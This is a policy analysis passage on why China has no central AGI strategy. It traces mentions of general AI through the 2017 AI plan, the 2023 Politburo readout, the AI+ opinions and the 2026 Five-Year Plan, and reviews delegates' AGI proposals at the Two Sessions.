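# AGI in Chinese national policy: why there is no central strategy, and how the goal appears at the Two Sessions

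## How national policy is made in China, and what an AGI policy would be

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks. China has state-backed institutes that pursue it, city and provincial governments that run programmes for it, and companies that name it as their aim. Yet as of December 2026 there was no known document from the national leadership devoted to AGI. The closest was half a sentence in the Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030, which *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), an issue of the newsletter AI Safety in China, translates as "exploring pathways towards AGI development". That translation is uncertain because the Chinese term, 通用人工智能, can also mean general-purpose AI. "General AI" is the safer English wherever the sense is in doubt.

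The importance of half a sentence in a Chinese policy document depends on who wrote the document, whom it binds, and what happens to the phrase after publication.

### Who makes policy

The Communist Party sets the direction and the government carries it out. The Politburo, with about two dozen members, is at the top of the Party, and Xi Jinping leads its seven-member Standing Committee. The Central Committee ranks below the Politburo and has some two hundred members, who normally meet in full seven times in five years. The State Council, headed by Premier Li Qiang, is the government's cabinet. Three of its ministries matter most for AI: the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the Ministry of Science and Technology, and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which is the planning ministry and also oversees computing infrastructure and data policy. Provinces and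 cities have their own governments, plans and money, and some of what foreigners call Chinese AI policy is really theirs. "The centre" means the national leadership of Party and state.

The making of the current Five-Year Plan shows that the Communist Party leads the state in setting policy. Harris (2026), in *Plenums and Plans in China*, traces the plan to a Central Committee meeting in July 2024. A working group headed by Xi then held a consultation from January to October 2025. It sent six research teams to the provinces and condensed more than a million comments into about 1,500 suggestions. The Central Committee issued its recommendations in October 2025, and the legislature approved the final plan, which follows them closely, on 12 March 2026. Harris notes that few adventurous ideas survive this process. Many people also review the text carefully, so its cautious wording on AGI is unlikely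 to be a mistake.

### What each kind of document commits the state to

China's central and local bodies produce a great many texts, which differ considerably in what they oblige anyone to do, though news reports tend to treat them all as "China's policy". The table lists them from the strongest commitment to the weakest.

| Text | Issuer | What it commits the state to |
|---|---|---|
| Five-Year Plan | State Council drafts on the Party's recommendations; the legislature approves | National priorities for five years, which all other plans must follow |
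| State Council plan or opinions | State Council | One subject in detail, often with goals, dates and ministries in charge |
| Government Work Report | The premier, every March | The government's priorities for the year |
| Politburo readout | The Party leadership, through state media | A direction, usually without tasks or money |
| Ministry notice | One or more ministries | Measures within those ministries' own remit |
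| Local measure | A province or city | Local money and targets, valid only there |
| Delegate's proposal | A member of the legislature or its advisory counterpart | A reply |

This list is ranked by commitment. The Politburo would come first if it were ranked by power, since everyone else on the list answers to it. But a Politburo readout is only a short summary of a meeting, and one sentence from it is weak support for a ministry's budget request.

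The State Council's circulars, notices, decisions and opinions fall outside the Law on Legislation and so lack the force of law, according to Climate Policy Radar, which catalogues laws and policies. Much of China's AI policy takes this form. The State Council issued the government's main AI strategy as a notice in 2017, and it set out AI+, the national initiative to put AI to use across the economy, in opinions in August 2025. Ministries and provinces still follow these documents because the State Council, China's cabinet, is their superior.

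The Five-Year Plan outranks everything else in the table, but it covers grain, forests, pensions and the army as well as technology. Most subjects get only a few lines, so the short AGI passage is weak evidence of how much the state has committed to AGI. A State Council plan can commit the state to far more on a single technology, which makes the lack of one for AGI, nine years after the one for AI, stronger evidence.

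### From a line in the plan to money and targets

On the day it approved the Five-Year Plan, the legislature also passed a law on how such plans work. *NPC 2026* (NPC Observer, 2026) notes that it is the first statute on the drafting, approval and execution of Five-Year Plans, and the first Chinese statute to give Party documents and institutions detailed roles. *Law on National Development Plans* (Wei, 2026) compares the final text with three earlier drafts. The final text sets out a sequence of steps.

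The NDRC and other ministries first write guidelines for carrying out the plan, and every region and department works out its own share. The yearly national plan then turns the main five-year indicators into annual targets. Ministries also write plans for their own sectors and must base them on the national plan. In February 2022 the research firm China Policy (2022) put the number of five-year plans at 150-odd and rising. Central government money must go first to the national plan's major strategic tasks, policy measures and projects.

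China Policy's *Two Sessions* (2026) finds that the link between planning and budgeting is still underdeveloped and that the procedures for settling conflicts between departments are unfinished.

A line about AGI in the five-year plan is at a disadvantage when the plan is carried out. The plan's last chapter, available in English in EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, separates two kinds of task. For binding indicators, and for tasks in public services, the environment and security, the government will break down the work and assign responsibility for it. For industrial development, it promises only a "favorable" policy and legal environment. Eight of the plan's 20 headline indicators are binding, and they cover years of schooling, carbon emissions, non-fossil energy, air, water, forests, grain and energy production. None of the 20 is specifically about AI or AGI.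 The closest is a non-binding target for the core digital industries to grow from 10.5% of GDP in 2024 to 12.5% in 2030.

The national plan's half-sentence about exploring AGI therefore has no indicator attached, and it is doubtful that exploration counts as a "major strategic task" with priority for central funds. But sector plans need a basis in the national plan, and a ministry that wanted to write an AGI plan in 2027 could cite the half-sentence as that basis.

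The link between meeting the plan's goals and winning promotion is weaker than accounts of Chinese policy often suggest. The planning law comes closest to making that link in article 34, under which implementation of the plan is an "important reference" for judging how well regions and departments do their duties. The article does not mention the promotion of individuals. In discussing how officials are selected, the plan's drafters make political commitment the primary criterion and only later mention better performance assessment, as something to work on.

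Serious scholarship does support the claim. Zhou Li'an, an economist at Peking University, describes Chinese local government as a political tournament in which officials compete for promotion on a few simple numbers, above all economic growth. But according to China Policy's summary of Zhou's recent work, officials now compete on many goals at once, an environmental or safety failure can block a career, and some officials respond by doing as little as possible. In a 2026 campaign, the Party also tells leaders at county level and above to prefer lasting results to showy ones. So the plan does shape incentives, as AI Safety in China maintains, but presumably most where results can be counted. With AGI there is nothing to count, so although a mayor may well want an AGI institute for the investment or the prestige, having "explored" a pathway would not help them compete with other mayors for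 promotion.

Analysts disagree about how much the plan steers. Harris thinks it has shrunk from a Soviet-style instruction manual into a handbook for Party officials, and is hardly a "blueprint" when private firms lead so much of the economy. China Policy thinks the new law strengthens central control, with the centre taking back discretion from local governments and ministries and setting the scope and limits of local experiments in advance. If so, city governments with AGI programmes will need the centre's backing more than before. But the law dates only from March 2026 and still lacked implementing rules when the firm wrote, so Harris's more modest view seems safer for now.

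Harris also shows why omissions from a plan are hard to interpret. The plan contains at most an indirect reference to the property collapse of 2021 and 2022, only coded language about a purge that has removed more than a hundred senior military officers, and almost nothing on military uses of AI. The leadership cares about all of these, so the lack of an AGI strategy is weak evidence that Chinese leaders do not care about AGI. It is much better evidence that they have not publicly told ministries and provinces to organise themselves around it.

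### The Two Sessions

The Five-Year Plan and the Government Work Report go before the Two Sessions, the parallel meetings that the National People's Congress (NPC) and the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC) hold each March.

The NPC is the legislature, with nearly 3,000 deputies. It is formally the highest organ of state power and can amend the constitution, fill the top state offices, pass basic laws, and approve the budget and the national plans. But it has never voted down an item on its agenda, and NPC Observer's *FAQs* accepts "rubber stamp" as a fair description of the full body. More than a third of the deputies are Party or government officials. The deputies' discussions do lead to limited changes in the documents before them, but a session lasts about a week, and a Standing Committee of around 175 members passes the vast majority of laws during the rest of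 the year. The CPPCC, with over 2,000 members, has even less power. It is an advisory body and passes no laws (China Daily, 2025).

In 2026, the NPC met from 5 to 12 March. Besides the Five-Year Plan, it adopted an environmental code, a law on ethnic unity and the planning law. The agenda included no AI law.

The outcome of the vote is known in advance, so people watch the Two Sessions mostly for the documents. At the sessions, the State Council and other institutions publicly report what they did last year and what they plan to do next. Kennedy (2025), in *Top Takeaways from China's Two Sessions*, calls the Government Work Report the government's most authoritative summary of its performance and goals. Small changes of wording in such texts can be the first public sign of a change in priorities, which is why AI Safety in China reviewed all 30 mentions of AI in the new Five-Year Plan.

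The sessions also give thousands of delegates a yearly chance to propose their own ideas, which foreign readers easily mistake for government policy. A single NPC deputy can send a suggestion to a ministry, which must reply. NPC Observer regards this as a way for citizens' preferences on politically harmless subjects to reach policymakers. When an AI executive who is also a delegate calls for a national AGI programme, that shows the subject is safe to raise, but the government may not agree.

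### Five tests for a central AGI policy

With so many kinds of text in play, it is easy to find "China's AGI policy" in a speech, a city notice or half a sentence. A stricter standard is useful. A central AGI policy is a document that meets all of these conditions:

1. The centre issued it, whether the Party leadership, the State Council or a national ministry acting for them. A Beijing or Shenzhen plan does not count.
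2. It is devoted to AGI. A text on AI in general with a line on AGI does not count.
3. It contains an account of what AGI is, at least one clear enough for an official to tell AGI work from other AI work.
4. It sets goals or dates.
5. It puts a named body in charge or provides money.

The New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan of July 2017 (the "2017 AI plan") already meets these requirements for AI as a whole. The State Council issued it, and the entire document is about AI (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017).

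The goals come in three steps. By 2020 China was to keep pace with advanced AI elsewhere in the world and have a core AI industry worth more than 150 billion yuan. By 2025 it was to achieve major breakthroughs in basic theory and have a core industry worth more than 400 billion yuan. By 2030 it was to be the world's primary centre of AI innovation, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan and related industries worth more than 10 trillion.

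The plan is equally clear about who is responsible. A high-level leading group on science reform coordinates the work, and a new office inside the Ministry of Science and Technology implements it. The plan is vaguer about money, listing sources from existing public funds to venture capital but giving no total. It still passes this test because it names a responsible office.

The State Council's AI plan is weakest on definition, because it never states what AI is. It lists AI's new characteristics, such as deep learning, human-machine collaboration and autonomous control, and then describes eight areas of basic theory and eight of key technology in some detail. A ministry official could tell from those lists what to fund, which is all the condition requires, though a stricter reader might say the plan fails it. An AGI document should not be held to a higher standard than this one.

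The same plan does not qualify as an AGI policy, because it mentions general AI only in passing, in a list of research topics. The 2026 half-sentence comes from the right issuer but meets none of the other conditions.

The standard applies only to published documents, so it cannot test for a secret programme. Evidence of one would have to come from elsewhere, such as chips, computing power and budgets. However, a Chinese national plan is normally meant to tell thousands of officials, firms and universities what the centre wants from them, and secrecy would hinder that.

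## What central documents say about AGI, 2017 to 2026

Three of the major policy texts that China's central authorities issued between July 2017 and December 2026 mention general AI: a list of research topics, the summary of a Politburo meeting, and the current Five-Year Plan. Each passage is at most one sentence long. The table lists them with the central authorities' other main texts on AI from those years.

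| Date | Text | What it contains on general AI |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | 2017 AI plan | One research topic in a list |
| October 2018 | Politburo study session on AI | Nothing |
| April 2023 | Politburo meeting on the economy | One sentence, which also covers risk |
| March 2024 and March 2025 | Government Work Reports | Nothing |
| April 2025 | Politburo study session on AI | Nothing |
| August 2025 | State Council opinions on AI+ | Nothing |
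| October 2025 | Party recommendations for the Five-Year Plan | Nothing |
| March 2026 | Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030 | Half a sentence |
| March 2026 | Government Work Report | Nothing |
| June 2026 | State Council meeting on AI | Nothing |
| July 2026 | Xi's speech at the World AI Conference | Nothing |

All the texts in the table come from the centre, so they pass the first of the five tests for a central AGI policy, but they fail the other four. None is devoted to AGI, explains what it is, sets a goal or date for it, or assigns it a named body or a budget.

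### A research topic and a Politburo sentence, 2017 to 2023

The 2017 AI plan mentions general AI once, in a box listing research subjects in basic theory. The entry on "big data intelligence" ends with mathematical models and theories of data-driven general AI (数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论). The plan's dated research goals concern other things, which in DigiChina's translation include AI with "autonomous learning ability" by 2025 and advances in brain-inspired, hybrid and swarm intelligence by 2030. In *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Heide notes that the plan and the documents that followed it rarely mention general systems.

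The plan also contains a safety formula that Chinese leaders still use, under which AI development must be "safe, reliable, and controllable".

Xi discussed AI on 31 October 2018 at a Politburo study session, where members hear an expert on one subject before Xi speaks. He called the faster development of AI a strategic question because it would affect whether China could seize the chances of a new technological revolution, according to *人工智能发展的中国之道* (2026), an article from the state news agency Xinhua carried by the Beijing news site Qianlong. Neither the session nor the 2021 Five-Year Plan included a statement on general AI. The plan listed "new generation AI" as one of seven frontier fields of science.

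That changed on 28 April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, when the Politburo met to discuss the economy. In a passage on building a modern industrial system, the published summary covers electric cars, charging stations, energy storage and power grids. It then says that China should take the development of general AI seriously, create good conditions for innovation, and take care to prevent risks (要重视通用人工智能发展，营造创新生态，重视防范风险), but it does not specify the risks.

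The April 2023 sentence on general AI came from an ordinary Politburo meeting, although AI Safety in China places it at a study session. A translators' note to *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), counts only two study sessions on AI through April 2025, one that month and one in October 2018. A study session on general AI would have meant a lecture and a speech by Xi on that subject alone, whereas in 2023 the subject got one sentence, after a mention of the power grid.

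The other description, in the ChinaTalk newsletter *Xi Talks AGI + The UK's S&T Policy Renaissance* by Irene and Westgarth, is that the sentence was the first use of the phrase in a statement attributed to Xi himself. However, the Chinese text that Heide reproduces attributes the sentence to the meeting (会议指出, "the meeting pointed out"). Xi chaired the meeting and presumably approved the wording, but the term is missing from the published accounts of his own remarks on AI in 2018 and 2025, and from the full text of the 2026 speech.

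The sentence had some effect. Within weeks the Beijing city government issued measures on general AI. Later in 2023 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology invited firms and institutes to compete for innovation tasks in four fields: the metaverse, humanoid robots, brain-computer interfaces and general AI. The ministry's call was a central government action on general AI, but it falls short of a central AGI policy because it also covers three other fields.

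### AI+ takes over, 2024 and 2025

After 2023, the term "general AI" disappeared from leading central documents for almost three years. Premier Li Qiang's Government Work Report of March 2024 briefly introduced AI+. The 2025 report was more specific, mentioning large models, phones and computers with built-in AI, and embodied AI, meaning AI in robots and other machines that act in the physical world. Neither report mentions general AI.

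Xi's second study session on AI, on 25 April 2025, was the leadership's best opportunity to adopt AGI as a goal. By then DeepSeek, a Chinese company that openly aims at AGI, had become famous around the world. But the Xinhua summary of the session, which CSET translated, does not mention AGI. According to the summary, Xi told the Politburo that China had to achieve breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools to "win superiority in the field of AI". He asked for concentrated work on high-end chips and basic software, AI that would speed up scientific discovery, and close ties between research and industry. The policy tools were to include intellectual property rules, taxes and government purchasing.

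Helen Toner of CSET, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* on that session, found this consistent with years of Party messaging. She also noticed that the summary omits generative AI, large language models, reasoning models and agents. The invited lecturer, Zheng Nanning, specializes in computer vision and pattern recognition, which were not the fields then attracting most attention. Regulators were already licensing large language models in April 2025, so the leadership plainly had a policy on them, although the summary does not name them. The summary's omission of AGI is therefore weak evidence of what the Politburo thinks about AGI.

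The session did bring new language on safety. Xi spoke of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. In the same forum, Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety consultancy, pointed out that Chinese leaders had not called AI risks unprecedented before, and that a whole paragraph on safety is unusual in such a summary. They added that Xi did not specify which risks he meant.

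Four months later the State Council (2025) issued its opinions on AI+, addressed to every province and every ministry. They are the fullest statement of what the centre wants from AI. The opinions set three dates:

- By 2027, AI should be deeply integrated with six fields, and new intelligent devices, agents and similar applications should have a penetration rate above 70%.
- By 2030, that rate should exceed 90%, and the "intelligent economy" should be an important source of growth.
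- By 2035, China should have entered a new stage of intelligent economy and society.

The opinions do not define the penetration rate, so it could be a share of people, firms or devices.

The six fields are science and technology, industry, consumption, people's wellbeing, governance and international cooperation. Geopolitechs' *China Releases "AI Plus" Policy* translates the instructions for each. In science, researchers are to build large scientific models and speed up original discoveries. In industry, the State Council wants firms to be organised around AI from the start and farms to use more robots and drones. Consumers are to get assistants, connected cars and AI companions. The wellbeing section covers AI teachers, health assistants, retraining and checks on the risk to jobs. Officials are to use AI in public services, disaster prevention and policing. Abroad, China presents AI as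 an international public good and backs the United Nations as the main forum for governing it.

The rest of the document covers what this requires: models, data, computing power, places to test applications, open-source communities, skilled people, law and safety. The safety provisions include the monitoring, warning and emergency systems that Xi asked for in April. The State Council also promised to improve security assessments and advance AI legislation.

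In the paragraph on models, where one would expect to find AGI, the State Council did not name it as the goal. The paragraph calls for deeper basic theory, new model architectures, more efficient training, better performance on complex tasks, and support for "multi-path technology exploration", all of which would help a laboratory trying to build AGI. The document's only numerical targets are for the use of AI.

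In October the Central Committee (2025) adopted the recommendations on which the Five-Year Plan is based. They likewise call for full implementation of AI+ and do not mention general AI. In December the Central Economic Work Conference, the leadership's annual meeting on the economy, added the wording "deepen and expand AI+" and called for better AI governance (China Electronics News, 2026).

The State Council's drafters seem to have added the half-sentence on general AI to the plan between October 2025 and March 2026, along with other details that were not in the Party's recommendations. The recommendations are much shorter than the plan and leave most technical matters to it, so the addition is not especially remarkable.

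### The half-sentence of March 2026

The Chinese phrase is 探索通用人工智能发展路径, "explore development paths for general AI". It ends a sentence that first encourages innovation in multimodal AI (which handles text, images and sound together), agents (which carry out tasks with little supervision), embodied intelligence, and swarm intelligence (many systems working as a group). A forum post, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, quotes the full sentence and notes how little space it takes up in the 140-page document.

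In EUCLERA's translation, the line appears in Part Four, on digital China, in the model algorithms section of a chapter on the supply of computing power, algorithms and data. The preceding sentence concerns more efficient ways to train and run models. The next concerns jointly developing general-purpose large models and models for particular industries, and using valuable applications to drive their improvement. None of the plan's 62 chapters has AI in its title, so the lack of a chapter on general AI is unsurprising. Its absence from the plan's future industries is more telling. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society, in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) on the plan, lists embodied intelligence, quantum technology, brain-computer interfaces, 6G and nuclear fusion among those industries, but not general AI.

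For general AI, the plan uses only the mild verb "explore". Elsewhere in the plan, the drafters use it for matters whose form they have not settled, such as new ways to organise research, new methods of training gifted students, and joint local management of education and science. They use stronger verbs when they know what they want. The algorithms section, which includes the line on general AI, opens with a promise to "accelerate breakthroughs" in basic theory and core technology. The State Council's AI+ opinions use a more urgent phrase, "accelerate the exploration" (加快探索), for AI-driven research methods. EUCLERA's English version of the plan has "actively exploring" for general AI, but the Chinese has no "actively", so the translation sounds slightly keener than the original.

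The half-sentence also has no date, no responsible body and no budget. AI Safety in China concludes that the wording implies neither a near-term timeline nor confidence in any one route. Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology policy, similarly argues in the DigiChina forum that Beijing has acknowledged AGI as a worthwhile pursuit for researchers without staking the future on it. She thinks the word "pathways" suggests work that will take years.

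The line may deserve more weight because it adds to earlier wording. Much of the plan's language on AI repeats the August 2025 AI+ opinions almost word for word, including the phrase about efficient training methods. The opinions already supported exploration along multiple technical paths, and the plan adds general AI as the goal of those paths. This is a real change, although it doesn't oblige anyone to do AGI research.

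The Government Work Report, which Li Qiang delivered at the same Two Sessions and which covers a single year, does not mention AGI. Costigan's reading is that AGI, though included in the five-year plan, was not urgent enough for the one-year plan. Li called for deeper AI+, faster adoption of agents, large-scale commercial use of AI in key industries and support for open-source communities. A China Daily article carried by the World Internet Conference (2026) singled out a new goal in the report, to create new forms of smart economy. The report was also the first Government Work Report to call for better AI governance.

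The ministers who spoke to the press during the sessions kept to the same subjects. Zheng Shanjie, who heads the NDRC, cited a projection that AI-related industries would produce more than 10 trillion yuan by 2030. Yin Hejun, the science minister, briefly listed AI among frontier technologies that need stronger research. He Rong, the justice minister, promised faster work on AI legislation. Li Lecheng, the industry minister, particularly emphasized safety and said that AI must be used by people, serve people and remain under their control. In AI Safety in China's account, none of the four raised AGI. Delegates to the sessions used the term more freely.

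#### Whether the line is a first

AI Safety in China describes the line as the first appearance of "AGI" in a major national policy document since 2023. The 2026 plan is the first Five-Year Plan to contain the term, but the State Council's 2017 AI plan had already used the same Chinese term. There is some reason to discount the 2017 mention as a research topic, since a subject for mathematicians is narrower than a "development path". But the 2026 line is also an item about research, in a paragraph about algorithms, so the same reasoning would also count against making much of it.

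#### Why the counts of AI mentions differ

Two sources also give different counts of how often the plan mentions AI, and neither explains its method. AI Safety in China counts 30 mentions. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, writing in the DigiChina forum, counts 52, compared with six in the 2021 plan.

Such counts diverge easily. The sentence on general AI contains the Chinese word for artificial intelligence once, but EUCLERA's English version contains "AI" three times, because the translators wrote "multimodal AI" and "AI agents" where the Chinese has only words for "multimodal" and "agents". Counts also depend on whether they include the name AI+, headings and text boxes, and on whether a passage that repeats the word counts once or several times. It is impossible to tell which of these produced the gap between 30 and 52. Both figures show that AI has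 become far more prominent since 2021, but they don't measure attention to AGI, which the plan mentions once.

#### The safety provisions

In April 2023 the Politburo put general AI and risk prevention in the same sentence. The 2026 plan separates them. Its line on general AI has no safety condition, while its provisions on risk apply to AI as a whole and are much more detailed than in 2021. They cover algorithm registration, security assessments, and risk management over an AI system's whole life, again with monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The only dangers the plan names are data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy. Several passages deal with jobs, including one on monitoring AI's effect on the labour market.

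The NDRC's report at the Two Sessions also called for faster construction of a framework to prevent and control AI safety risks. The NPC Standing Committee promised more research on AI legislation, in nearly the same words as the year before. Nothing in these texts is specific to highly capable or general systems.

### From the plan to December 2026

The State Council discussed AI again on 29 June 2026, at one of the regular executive meetings that the premier chairs. According to Wei Yukun's Xinhua report, *国务院常务会议解读* (2026), the meeting called for faster work on key technologies and very large computing clusters, more high-quality data, and support for companies that do basic research and "frontier exploration" (前沿探索). It also called for deepening the AI+ initiative, for rules on ethics, testing and certification, and for safety supervision that varies with the type and level of risk. Xinhua's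 report does not mention general AI.

The June wording on computing was firmer than the March plan's. In EUCLERA's translation, the plan includes only feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale" clusters, while the June meeting called for faster construction of them. The State Council thus made a tentative line more urgent within months. It did not do this for general AI, unless "frontier exploration" by companies is a discreet reference to it. That is possible, but the phrase could describe almost any ambitious research.

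Wei Yukun also put China's core AI industry in 2025 at more than 1.2 trillion yuan, with over 6,200 firms. If that figure measures the same thing as the 2030 target in the 2017 AI plan, China passed the target five years early. The centre would then have good reason to write a new AI plan with a new long-term goal, and AGI would be an obvious candidate. No such plan had appeared by early December.

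Xi spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July. *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (Vaid, 2026) reported that it was his first time attending in person. The official English text of his speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), does not mention AGI or superintelligence. On development, Xi spoke of AI moving from the digital world into the physical one and benefiting every industry. He announced 5,000 training places for people from developing countries and welcomed the founding in Shanghai of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

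In the passages on safety, Xi asked how people should get along with machines that have begun to think. He called for AI to be a "trusted tool" that is "always under human control", and said that faster technical progress made it more important to improve measures against loss of control (防范失控). Researchers who worry about loss of control are usually thinking of very capable and fairly autonomous systems. Xi therefore publicly addressed a danger that many people associate with AGI, but he did not name AGI as a danger or an aim.

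The two summits with Donald Trump added little on this point. After the September meeting, the United States announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The "super intelligence" label raises a question of naming but does not commit China to build anything. After the November meeting, China's account again included the words "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

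#### Later plans and projects

An AGI policy could also have appeared in the sector plans that the State Council issued through 2026 to carry out the Five-Year Plan. Liu (2026), in *国务院印发规划*, describes the June employment plan, under which AI+ should create new kinds of work and AI should improve job services. According to Labour Daily's *AI知识产权保护写入“十五五”规划* (2026), the intellectual property plan is the first national plan of its type to deal with rights in AI-generated material. Both plans deal with the effects of AI or the conditions for using it. Yao and Wang (2026), in *国务院印发《教育发展“十五五”规划》*, cover the education plan, which has 23 main tasks and 15 major projects, but do not mention general AI.

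AGI is more likely to appear in the plans of research bodies. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, the country's largest state research organisation, published its own plan on 28 September. Lu (2026), in *中国科学院发布“十五五”规划*, reports that a whole chapter is about AI, but that it focuses on how AI will change research. The academy wants a foundation model for science named Panshi, better scientific data, and "intelligent scientist systems" (智能科学家系统).

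A day later Yin Hejun described the national research tasks that the science ministry is preparing under the Five-Year Plan. According to China News Service, in *科技部：体系化布局一批国家重大科技任务* (2026), he grouped AI with quantum technology and biomanufacturing, for work on core technologies from basic research to application. Intelligent scientist systems appeared again, this time under basic research with synthetic biology and controlled fusion. Yin presented them as a tool for science, though the name suggests an AI that does a scientist's work, which would arguably be closer to AGI than anything else on the ministry's list. The report does not mention general AI.

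The NDRC made the year's last major statement on AI in November. The state broadcaster CCTV reported in *"十五五"时期我国将深化拓展"人工智能+"行动* (2026) that the ministry would use practical applications to drive technical innovation, starting with dangerous, dirty or exhausting jobs such as mining, work at height and disaster rescue. It would also continue to build national test bases for AI in manufacturing, energy, transport and medicine. Eight months after the Five-Year Plan, the ministry that oversees its execution described the plan's AI work entirely in terms of AI+.

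AI+ has led to further policy plans, but the half-sentence on general AI has no known follow-up of this kind from central bodies. The State Council issued its AI+ opinions in August 2025. By April 2026 the Ministry of Education (2026) and four other central bodies had published an action plan for AI+ in education that cites the opinions as its basis. In July the Chongqing municipal government's *重庆市"十五五"人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026) adopted the State Council's national target of a penetration rate above 90% for intelligent devices and agents by 2030.

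The opening of Chongqing's AI plan cites the city's own five-year plan and unnamed "relevant national plans" as its basis. This is slight further evidence that the centre had not issued a new national plan for AI or AGI by then, since the city would have had good reason to cite one by name.

By early December 2026, no central AGI document, AGI sector plan or national AGI project was publicly known. A State Council plan for AGI would have been front-page news in China, so one is unlikely to have been missed. A call for research on general AI would be easier to miss, because ministries publish large numbers of application guidelines for national research projects, mainly for the scientists who might apply, and the call could appear under a technical name. A ministry that meant to act on the half-sentence might also not have finished, because the legislature had approved it less than nine months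 earlier. The AI+ education plan took a little over seven months to follow the opinions on which it rests.

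## How delegates raise AGI at the Two Sessions

Individual delegates have publicly asked for the AGI policy that the central documents lack. In March 2023 a CPPCC member proposed that China pursue AGI as it had once pursued nuclear weapons, and a year later an NPC deputy called for a national plan covering AGI. State newspapers reported both men's views. The centre has since done much of what delegates wanted on computing power, open-source software and AI planning, but it has not announced an AGI programme.

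### Motions, suggestions and proposals

NPC deputies can submit motions (议案) and suggestions (建议). They use motions to ask the legislature to act, usually by passing or amending a law. A motion needs the backing of a whole delegation, such as a province's, or of at least 30 deputies, and the presidium that runs the session decides what happens to it. A single deputy can file a suggestion to ask a ministry or another state body to do something. That body normally has three months to reply, or six if the matter is complicated.

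CPPCC members can file advisory proposals (提案), alone or in groups, and so can the eight minor parties that exist under Communist Party leadership. A CPPCC committee screens the proposals and passes those it accepts to the relevant ministries, which must reply.

A delegate does not need an ally in government to call for an AGI programme. Delegates file more than ten thousand suggestions and proposals a year. In *Two Sessions on AI*, a 2024 article for ChinaTalk, Yu points out that the texts are not public, so outsiders rely on what delegates tell the press.

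Local governments can answer a proposal favourably without promising what it asks for. In 2026 He Xibin, a deputy in Fujian's provincial congress, asked the province to support an AI industrial park in Minqing county. The reply, Fujian Provincial Department of Finance's *关于省十四届人大四次会议第20261657号建议的答复* (2026), has the grade "A", which Chinese governments generally give to requests they have met or can meet. The department listed 121 million yuan for the digital economy and 37 new government investment funds, and said existing funds could support AI companies, but it promised nothing to the park.

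Shanghai's Pudong New Area handled a proposal on large AI models in much the same way. In its reply, *对浦东新区政协七届四次会议第044号提案的答复* (2025), the district's Science, Technology and Economic Commission recorded the outcome as "resolved or adopted". Much of the reply describes what Pudong already had, including more than 600 AI companies, a robotics centre and support policies.

One central ministry's reply to a proposal is known in outline. At the 2024 sessions, the Chinese Peasants and Workers Democratic Party, one of the eight minor parties, filed a proposal on developing the generative AI industry. The Ministry of Science and Technology replied on 14 August that AI legislation was advancing in an orderly manner, according to MLex's *China's AI legislation is advancing in an orderly manner, ministry says* (2024). The reply became public some weeks later. In March 2026 the NPC Standing Committee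 was still promising research on AI legislation.

It is unclear whether any ministry has published a reply to a proposal on general AI. Such a reply could be the most direct evidence of why China has no AGI strategy. But judging by the replies above, a ministry would probably thank the delegate and list its existing AI programmes even if it thought the idea was bad.

### Zhu Songchun and "Two Bombs, One Satellite"

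Zhu Songchun made the most ambitious request in March 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT. Zhu is a computer scientist at Peking University, a CPPCC member and the director of the state-backed Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. According to ChinaTalk's *AI Proposals at 'Two Sessions'*, he proposed raising AGI to the level of a modern "Two Bombs, One Satellite" (两弹一星).

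"Two Bombs, One Satellite" is the Chinese name for the state programme that built the country's first nuclear weapons, the missiles to carry them, and its first satellite. China tested an atomic bomb in October 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, and put the satellite into orbit in April 1970. From 1962, the nuclear work was coordinated by a special committee under Premier Zhou Enlai, which could call on scientists, factories and materials from across the ministries and the army. China was very poor and had lost its Soviet advisers in 1960. Chinese politicians and scientists still cite the programme as proof that the state can catch up in a technology that foreigners will not share if it concentrates its resources.

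Zhu wanted the national government to plan groups of AGI laboratories, companies and investment funds under domestic control, covering everything from research to industry. A programme run like the nuclear one would easily pass three of the tests for a central AGI policy, which are who issues it, what it is about and whether a body is in charge.

Zhu argued from security and rivalry with the United States. He called AGI the "atomic bomb" of information technology and expected it to disrupt military affairs, industry, social governance and "cognitive confrontation", a Chinese military term for contests over what people believe. He said the first country to achieve it would hold an "ace in the hole". He also pointed to American spending. Microsoft had put more than $3 billion into OpenAI and planned to add $10 billion, and the United States had supposedly invested more than $2 billion in university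 AGI laboratories. The university figure is hard to check because its only stated source is "a credible public document".

The comparison with the bomb has some merit. In both cases, China was behind and foreign governments were limiting what it could buy. If advanced chips are scarce, giving them to one national project instead of spreading them over dozens of companies has an obvious appeal.

But the two problems differ in ways that affect how a state would organise the work. When China began its nuclear programme, other countries had already exploded atomic bombs, so its physicists knew that a bomb could be built, and a test would show whether they had succeeded. In 2023 nobody had built AGI, and there was no agreed route to it. Zhu himself said that six months earlier many Chinese experts had thought it unreachable. The state was also the only customer for the bomb, whereas companies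 could sell each improvement in a language model to the public and use the income to pay for the next, so a state that took over that work might slow it down.

Zhu also stood to gain from a national AGI programme, since it would need institutes to lead it and he ran one with general AI in its name.

### The other requests of 2023

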